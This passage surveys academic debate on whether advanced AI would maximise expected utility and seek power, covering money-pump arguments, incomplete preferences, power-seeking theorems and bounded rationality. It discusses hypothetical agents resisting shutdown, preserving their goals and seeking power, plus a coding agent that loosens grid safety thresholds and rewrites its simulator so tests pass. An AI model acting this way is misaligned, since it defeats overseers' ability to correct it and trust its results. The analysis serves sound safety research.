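Several commenters objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One would apply the term to any theorem that derives a property of an agent from principles it follows, which would include Von Neumann and Morgenstern's. He compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, don't always hold. Thornley replied that people can define the term as they like, but the premise about dominated strategies remains unproven. The complaint about the title is fair, since these are real theorems that bear on coherence. But Thornley is right on the substance, because the argument for AI risk depends on the unproven premise, whatever the theorems are called.

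The same commenter also thought that Thornley was attacking an extreme position, since one can easily imagine a very powerful AI that satisfies the axioms everywhere except in one trivial case that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was denying a much weaker claim, namely that every agent that isn't a maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in every situation.

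### The egg and the album

Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. You might be exactly indifferent, or you might have no settled comparison between them. Thornley tells these apart by adding a dollar to the egg. If you were indifferent, you would now prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollar bills would make you prefer that pot. If you still have no preference, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

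No utility function fits this pattern. If having no preference meant equal utility, the album would have the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar. The egg and the egg plus a dollar would then have equal utility, but you prefer the egg with the dollar.

An agent that starts with the egg plus a dollar (A+) may swap it for the album (B), because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It may then swap B for the egg alone (A), because it doesn't prefer B to A. It has now lost a dollar and gained nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

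The agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never take something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent refuses A and keeps the album. This makes it no worse off by its own standards, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to refuse an option it prefers, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would not have turned X down.

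Gustafsson has a second pump for completeness that is meant to force a loss, and it relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. On this view, an agent holding the album should ignore the dollar it gave up earlier, just as people should ignore sunk costs. Thornley's rule violates the principle because the agent's answer to the same offer depends on its history. The principle may be a good standard of rationality, but using it to predict what AI will do requires the further claim that capable systems will follow it. A program that keeps a list of what it has turned down need not follow it. One commenter pointed out that keeping such a list takes memory that the agent could perhaps use better elsewhere. That is a disadvantage, but it isn't a sure loss of the kind that money pumps are meant to force.

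Thornley points out that Omohundro overlooks preferential gaps when deriving expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro treats preferences without cycles as if they formed a full ranking, but the preferences over the egg, the album and the extra dollar contain no cycle and still don't form one.

Thornley reports that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume complete preferences, so an agent with incomplete preferences might escape those too.

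Bales is less convinced. He treats a preference as just a disposition to choose, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if preferences are understood that way, though he doesn't defend this in detail. Some of Thornley's commenters went further and argued that an agent that sticks to its past choices will look from outside as if its preferences were complete, and that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. Thornley replied that outward behaviour means little until we say what the preferences are about. If an agent pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, it is wasting money if it cares about flavours but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Once we specify that the preferences are about flavours, or about eggs and albums, an observer can detect a gap in the preferences by adding a dollar to one option and seeing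 whether the choices change.

### Would the agent fill in its gaps?

An agent with gaps in its preferences might do better without those gaps, even if it can already avoid sure losses. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would, and that such agents will therefore tend to complete their preferences. They model an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a change. This model is natural because Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, showed that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

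In their example, John and David are a committee sharing a pizza. John gives mushroom a utility of 2, anchovy 1 and pepperoni 3. David gives mushroom 1, anchovy 3 and pepperoni 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both give up these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. The committee now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

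Whether David accepts this bargain depends on how often each offer comes up. If the pepperoni offer is three times as common as the anchovy offer, the bargain lowers his average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, anchovy turns up as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

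Wentworth and Lorell conclude that avoiding dominated strategies implies utility maximisation for agents that can make commitments or modify themselves. They also list weaknesses in their argument. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and it assumes they look ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade.

The second weakness is important. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that the losses come from the veto rule, which is only one way to make decisions with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has the egg and could swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. The agent will keep the egg if it vetoes every swap it doesn't positively prefer, but if it plans both swaps together, it can get the extra dollar without filling any gap in its preferences.

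Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this idea into theorems. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It rules out any plan that is worse than another plan that is or was available to it, and may choose any of the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds when outcomes are uncertain, and it requires only a weakened form of transitivity. In the pizza example, the rule would exclude the veto policy from the start, because John and David both do better under the contract.

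Petersen also argues that such an agent would not gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, provided it knows what choices it may face. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. The agent may have to settle some comparisons if it meets options it had never considered, but Petersen proves that there is a limit to this. For example, if the agent can compare eggs with eggs and albums with albums but never an egg with an album, there will always be at least one egg option and one album option between which it still chooses arbitrarily.

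In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth answered that this is the wrong thing to prove. Petersen's agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. An agent that picks a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, rather than one in which someone does, may actively prevent people from pressing it. This matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI that lets people switch it off.

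Petersen's theorems show that an agent that can plan ahead doesn't need complete preferences to avoid sure losses. Wentworth is also right that the behaviour of an agent with incomplete preferences may look just like a maximiser's in any one run. This makes incomplete preferences much less reassuring for safety than they first appear. It doesn't restore the original prediction, though, because the argument doesn't show which utility function the agent will appear to have, or whether it will appear to have the same one in the next run.

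Avoiding sure losses also leaves open how an agent with gaps in its preferences should choose between some gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances as the right plus a dollar, so it seems the obvious choice. But if the agent could see inside, it would have no preference between the boxes, however the coin had landed. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must prefer the left box, and rejects a rival principle that permits choosing either.

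### Would AI avoid exploitation anyway?

Even if every departure from expected utility exposed an agent to some possible money pump, the argument would still depend on advanced AI removing every such vulnerability. The case for expecting this, which is essentially Yudkowsky's, is that the processes that make a system capable also tend to remove its wasteful inconsistencies.

Bales accepts that there is some pressure of this kind but doubts that it turns agents into full expected utility maximisers. Company boards face strong competition, and many of them decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three directors, and Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then cyclic, even if each director's are transitive. Companies keep this system, presumably because the cycles do little harm in practice or because voting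 has other advantages.

As Bostrom noted, incoherence does an agent little harm if no clever bookmaker exploits it. Bales adds that the bookmaker would have to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer, and that someone who wants to take advantage of an AI has other methods. Fraud, threats and superior knowledge of the stock market all work on agents that satisfy every axiom. Developers might protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

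An inconsistent AI might not even want a consistent successor. Take the agent at the start of this section, which prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. A successor with transitive preferences would have to give up at least one of these. If it ranked C above B and B above A, it would pay to exchange A for C, and the original agent would see this as paying to get something worse. (Bales also discusses how much computation full consistency would take, which is a large enough problem to need separate treatment.)

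His point about exploiters is less persuasive for ordinary waste like the circular taxi rides, where the traveller loses time and money without being cheated. Bales acknowledges that an agent can suffer such losses without an exploiter, but argues that this justifies only immunity to them in situations the agent is likely to meet, which seems right.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that even if an AI does choose as an expected utility maximiser would, we can't predict anything about what it will do from that alone. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the agent does exactly what it would in fact do at each point, and 0 to every other history. The agent's actual behaviour maximises this function, whether the agent is running a company or twitching on the floor.

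By the same method, the agent's trades in the money pump count as rational, just as riding in circles would be rational for someone who likes taxis. The 3 that the agent spends is a loss only if the agent cares about which good it ends up with and how much money it has left. The preference axioms don't include that assumption, since they apply equally well to preferences over final holdings and to preferences over entire histories.

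If utilities can depend on any detail of history, every agent maximises expected utility and no agent can be money-pumped, so maximisation rules out no behaviour. If utilities depend only on something simpler, such as final holdings, maximisation does rule out some behaviour, but someone has to explain why an AI would care only about such outcomes.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. She first replies that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while people worried about AI want to know what is likely. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more common without ruling any out.

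Her other reply is that behaviour that an observer can explain as coherent may still come from a system in conflict with itself. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees.

Grace applies this to an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for an evening membership with morning classes they can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is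 wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. The program has a reason to change if it can notice the waste, and its makers and competitors give it further reasons.

She expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of purchases. It will then be much the same agent, but it will waste less and so get more of what it already wanted. A system could still become the twitching agent, but few that start out wanting money, points or clicks would.

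This is a good answer to Shah, but it assumes that the system already has something like preferences. Grace says that the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system without them, although its makers' preferences might have a similar effect. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People still violate independence in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though a machine that can redesign itself might change much faster. She concludes that coherence creates a real incentive, but one that may not be strong enough to determine what happens.

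### The argument that remains

Bales's weaker version of the argument still relies on this incentive but is not presented as a proof. It either omits continuity or openly assumes it as a simplification. On this version, training should push AI closer to expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations that the AI meets often or where mistakes cause large losses. It is reasonable to expect training to push AI away from circular preferences, which waste resources whenever the agent acts on them repeatedly. There is much less reason to expect this for preferential gaps, because an agent that plans ahead can keep them without any sure loss.

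The weaker version also needs independent evidence about what AI systems want. Bales suggests that this might come from studying current training methods, if later systems are recognisably developed from today's, or from an argument that capable agents tend to have simple goals. A system that values each chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would be far more predictable than one that might value any possible history, and also more worrying, for the reasons Omohundro gave. But the prediction would then come mostly from the assumption about chess rather than from the axioms.

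## Whether utility maximisers would seek power

If an advanced AI system maximises expected utility but nobody knows its utility function, one way to predict what it will do is to ask which actions would be best under most utility functions. If staying switched on and gathering resources were best under nearly all of them, there would be a mathematical basis for Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. Predicting that the system would do these things would not require assuming that it had a particular goal, such as winning at chess.

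### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and bring about any one of three other outcomes, A, B or C. We don't know its goals, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of getting the highest utility, so the agent stays on in 3/4 of cases to bring about A, B or C. With 99 outcomes in place of those three, it would stay on 99% of the time.

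Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory on this kind of counting, and their version doesn't need random draws. Take any four different utilities, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. S gets the 10 in 6 of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. So whatever numbers we start with, three quarters of the reassignments favour staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it wins this kind of vote among the reassignments of every reward function. (A reward function gives a number to each state of the environment, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.)

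Their theorems concern finite Markov decision processes, which have a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other way of acting would earn it more reward.

The main theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state, or cycle of states, where it ends up for good matters. Suppose the agent can reach two sets of such end points, and relabelling the states turns one set into part of the other. Then at least as many reassignments of reward favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, provided these end points don't overlap with the rest of the agent's useful end points. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so optimal policies tend to avoid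 it if there are other states where the agent could stay for good. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a "game over" screen. Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average reward that an optimal agent could get across many reward functions. In the toy case, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 after shutdown and 3/4 when the agent can choose between A, B and C. Acting optimally usually involves seeking power in this sense, but Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions.

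All these results depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the agent can leave any of nine different notes behind before people switch it off, and may care which. There are now nine ways to be switched off and three to stay on, so it stays on in only a quarter of cases. If instead its utility depends only on whether it is on or off, A, B and C count as one outcome, and it stays on half the time. A real system can presumably bring about more outcomes by staying on than by choosing how to be switched off, which favours the original count, but this doesn't follow from the theorem and is a judgement about the world and about what the system might care about.

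The distribution of goals matters just as much. Developers don't choose reward functions at random. If training gave 95% of agents a goal under which accepting shutdown was best, and gave the other 5% random goals, about 4% of agents would avoid shutdown (0.05 × 3/4). Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

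### Trained systems

Turner and colleagues noted that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expected their main conclusions to generalise. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) added that training by reward changes a neural network, and so affects how it will behave in new situations, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep pursuing reward there. A theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function may therefore not describe the policies that training with that function produces.

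They replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their simplified Pac-Man, the possible endings are death, a cherry and an apple. Suppose each setting that leads to death can be matched with two settings of its own that lead to fruit. Then at least twice as many settings keep Pac-Man alive as kill him. A utility maximiser meets this condition. So does a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1, but a rule that always picks death does not.

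In the toy case, a program that chose among S, A, B and C at random would also avoid shutdown 3/4 of the time, exactly as often as the maximiser. The tendency to avoid shutdown is by itself less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from the number of outcomes and needs no planning. Unlike the random program, the maximiser will give something up or work around an obstacle to stay on when it prefers to.

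Turner and Tadepalli apply retargetability to training as a whole, treating the reward function as the setting. They argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want to direct them to many different tasks, and they speculate that such methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over people. But their theorem is again about most settings, and developers try to find unusual ones, so it may not apply to the reward functions they choose.

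### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power, resources and technology would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates the two. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest, so power's usefulness doesn't show that they would disempower humanity to get it.

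An expected utility maximiser's utility function already includes the trade-offs among all its goals, so for such an agent the objection depends only on how much utility it gives up to gain power. In the toy case, with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent stays on 75% of the time if it loses no utility by resisting shutdown. This falls to 55% if resisting lowers its utility by 0.2, and to 27% if resisting lowers it by 0.5.

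Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents this ignorance by spreading probability over all the desires she could have. Every way the world could turn out has the same expected value for her, values above and below that average are equally likely, and learning how much she wants one world reveals nothing about how much she wants another. Gallow counts Sia's own actions as part of a "world" so as not to rule out the possibility that she cares about them. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to conquer humanity.

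Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. The toy case gives a figure of 3/4 for staying on because the agent there can choose among A, B and C afterwards. If one of the three were instead selected at random, with probability 1/3 each, the agent would compare S with the average of A, B and C. It would be equally likely to prefer either, so it would stay on half the time.

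Gallow does find some biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, at least if Sia's desire for each world follows the same bell curve. Suppose she has several acts to choose from, one leading to a known world and another spread evenly over four. The average of four independent values has half the spread of a single value, so the second act is less likely to be the best on offer. (It is also less likely to be the worst.)

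Sia also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. If a game offers a different prize each day and ends when she takes one, she takes today's prize only if she prefers it to every later one. With ten equally promising prizes, she waits on the first day 90% of the time, by the same calculation as in the toy case.

The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them knowing that her changed self will choose a. Since she may care about the change itself, she has three worlds to compare: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with new ones. If the values of all three come from one distribution, she keeps her desires in 2/3 of cases. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality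 does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items: survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Wanting more choices need not lead an agent to favour survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play.

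The result about pairs of acts still allows one first step to be much more likely than others. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans, and nine of them start with building better tools, because the tools make nine different projects possible. If all ten plans are equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best plan starts with building tools. Gallow's bias towards later choices also predicts this. His claim about technology, that some decisions don't work this way, is true but doesn't establish how common they are. Replying to comments on the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which of the biases would outweigh the others in a particular decision. He also asked anyone who rejected his way of spreading probability over desires to say which distribution they would use instead.

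Gallow thinks the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence. A world without humans may be more predictable, but trying to get rid of them might leave a lot to chance, since the result depends on how they respond. Other thinking beings also tend to force decisions on an agent, so removing them might leave it with fewer choices. Sia might resist people who want to change her desires, but they might be useful to her in other ways. A bias can also make an act more likely without making it probable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are very unlikely.

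### When power is a useful prediction

Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), tries to rescue what is true in the claim about power. His assumptions about random goals are weaker than Gallow's in one respect, because he doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. He requires only that swapping utilities between outcomes makes no difference to how likely they are, that no pattern of utilities is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The agent maximises expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. (Tarsney is himself sceptical of the argument that money pumps would force it to.)

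He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

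This approach favours survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Gallow would deny that the two lotteries are the same, because in his framework a world where Sia is alive and idle differs from one where she is destroyed, and she might prefer either. So the two philosophers disagree about survival partly because they define utility over different things.

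Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and ranking such options by power often fails. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets an equal chance of the other three. In position Y, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers X, where its expected utility is 1, to Y, where it is 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 prefers Y, because it expects 1/2 there and only 1/3 from X. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no ranking of all positions by power can predict the choices of random agents under every distribution that meets his conditions.

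The claim becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With that much power, it would not have to trade one kind of control for another, so it matters less whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Most maximisers will find such power tempting unless they already expect to do very well without it or the attempt would sacrifice much of what they value. Suppose success gives an agent a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. A hard-to-please agent that expects 0.1 if it doesn't try will try with a 15% chance of success, but an easy-to-please agent that expects 0.95 won't try even with a 90% chance.

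Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what future AI systems will do if they instead live among many others of similar strength, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza the others suggested, everyone has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

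### Goals that designers get partly wrong

Developers try to give AI systems good goals but may only partly succeed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this situation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A designer has a true reward function that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. This function is too complicated to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy fixed from the start. Marklund et al. call the proxy consequentialist because it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

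One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve its score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

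Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best average result the designer could get from a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best average result the designer could get from an extremely capable agent maximising a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this to be much worse, since the agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

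Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold. A simplified case shows why this minimum can be large. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reachable, but the designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be. The agent picks the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which is on average about 1,000 places down the ranking. The designer therefore needs roughly 1,000 safe outcomes at the top. Picking out one safe outcome takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information, so the whole list takes about 6,600 bits.

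In general, the proxy must contain at least D/q bits. q is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V differs from one that lands heads with probability ε, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. V is the safety threshold, and ε is the average result of optimising the unrelated reward function plus half its standard deviation. For the coding agent, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

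The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other and of what the agent can reach, so a designer who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. In this version, q is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that q could be as small as before in a special case where the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them.

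That seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent can nearly always reach some outcome in the group "the grid goes on running as before", even if it could never reproduce an exact series of sensor readings. If the designer can describe such a group reliably, q is close to 1 and the theorem demands far less information. (The formula gives only a minimum, so this wouldn't prove that the proxy was safe.)

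The agent in the theorem is capable because it knows its environment. It knows the chances of every outcome under every policy, and chooses the policy that is best for the proxy. A coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. In a further theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, a penalty keeps the agent close to the harmless uninformed policies. If some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others, then however strictly information is limited, there is some proxy and some strength of penalty with which the agent beats the uninformed baseline. The theorem doesn't give the right strength or guarantee a large improvement.

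The danger here arises because the proxy is fixed and leaves out some of what the designer wants. It doesn't come from random goals, since the proxy may contain a good deal of information about what the designer wants. The theorems don't cover objectives that score actions directly, for instance by how closely they match a person's actions, or objectives that people keep correcting while the agent works.

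Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. Applying the results to the resulting systems requires further argument, because developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective while people use it, and they leave the question of when it would be safe to future work.

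## What limited computation does to the ideal models

Most of the theorems about power assume an agent that always finds the best policy. A real machine needs time, memory and energy to find it. Even a much simpler task, checking that a set of beliefs is consistent, can be too much for it. One way to check is to go through every combination of true and false. There are 4 combinations for two statements, as in the medication example, 1,024 for ten, and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, for 100. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to check all the combinations for 100 statements.

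Cleverer methods skip most rows of the truth table, and programs often settle practical problems with far more than 100 statements. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Logic that can express "all" and "some" is harder still. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every argument in such a logic, whether it is valid. So unless physics allows machines that can do what no program can, nobody can build a reasoner that draws every valid conclusion, however fast computers become.

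Probability theory requires what philosophers call logical omniscience, the ability to see everything that follows from one's beliefs, because anything that follows from certainties must have a probability of 1. Suppose someone is certain of the rules of arithmetic but gives a 50% probability to 3,337 being a prime number. They would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is prime, and they would be certain to lose the 50 cents, because 3,337 = 47 × 71. By the standard of sure losses, this person is as incoherent as the one who gave both rain and no rain a 60% chance. Yet it is sensible to be unsure before doing the division. Savage himself raised this problem in 1967, with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π.

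A logically omniscient agent would also gain nothing by thinking, since it would already have every answer that thinking could give. The ideal models therefore don't address when to stop thinking and act, which every real machine has to settle.

### AIXI

The most complete definition of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, giving more weight to those that a shorter program could generate. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. AIXI updates these weights as observations come in and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

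LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* lists AIXI among the ideals that nobody can build directly. AIXI isn't computable, though *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that computable programs can come as close as you like to its performance. A program could store AIXI's first thousand or million actions in a table and perform almost as well, because later rewards count for very little. But no program can produce these tables for every length, since that would amount to computing AIXI.

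AIXI has another problem that unlimited computing power would not solve. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of universal machine, a computer that can run any program. For sequence prediction alone, the choice hardly matters, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. (A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with.) Suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button. Its prior puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while AIXI presses left, but permanently stops giving reward once it presses right. Pressing left never produces evidence against this environment, because a normal one would look the same. Say total reward lies between 0 and 1, always pressing left yields 0.02, and the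 punishing environment has 99% of the weight. Pressing right then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI keeps pressing left, even if pressing right would bring the maximum reward.

In another of their examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits. With certain priors, it gets only one bit in three right indefinitely, which is worse than tossing a coin. The choice of prior also undermines a well-known measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. These weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Some choices put AIXI near the bottom of the scale, and others put an agent that does nothing near the top.

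These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines that define them should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Making AIXI explore more would help it discover that the right button is safe, but an agent that explores enough to guarantee this must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. So even if we know that an agent reasons ideally and what it wants, we also need to know what it believed at the start to predict its behaviour.

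The original AIXI can only maximize reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the total utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In the paper's example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting another step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

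Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how AIXI should interpret programs that stop producing predictions. The agent could treat the end of the predictions as its death, or it could treat it as ignorance of what comes next and assume the worst. The choice can reverse a decision. In one environment they describe, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is multiplied by one half, and this weight halves with each later step. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the end of the predictions means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance and the worst possible reward is 1 per step. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing predictions correspond to death.

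Their extension gives the orthogonality thesis a precise form, since the same ideal reasoning works with an enormous range of goals.

### Four notions of rationality

Simon's response to limited computation was to accept options that are good enough. In the 1990s the AI researcher Stuart Russell looked for a standard that a real machine could meet while still being the best of its kind. He distinguished four notions of rationality:

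- Perfect rationality: the machine always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its information.
- Calculative rationality: the machine would find that action if the world waited long enough. A chess program that searches every possible continuation has this property, but it would lose on time.
- Metalevel rationality: the machine also chooses its computations well, and thinks further only if the likely improvement in its decision is worth the delay.
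- Bounded optimality: the machine runs the best program for its limits and environment.

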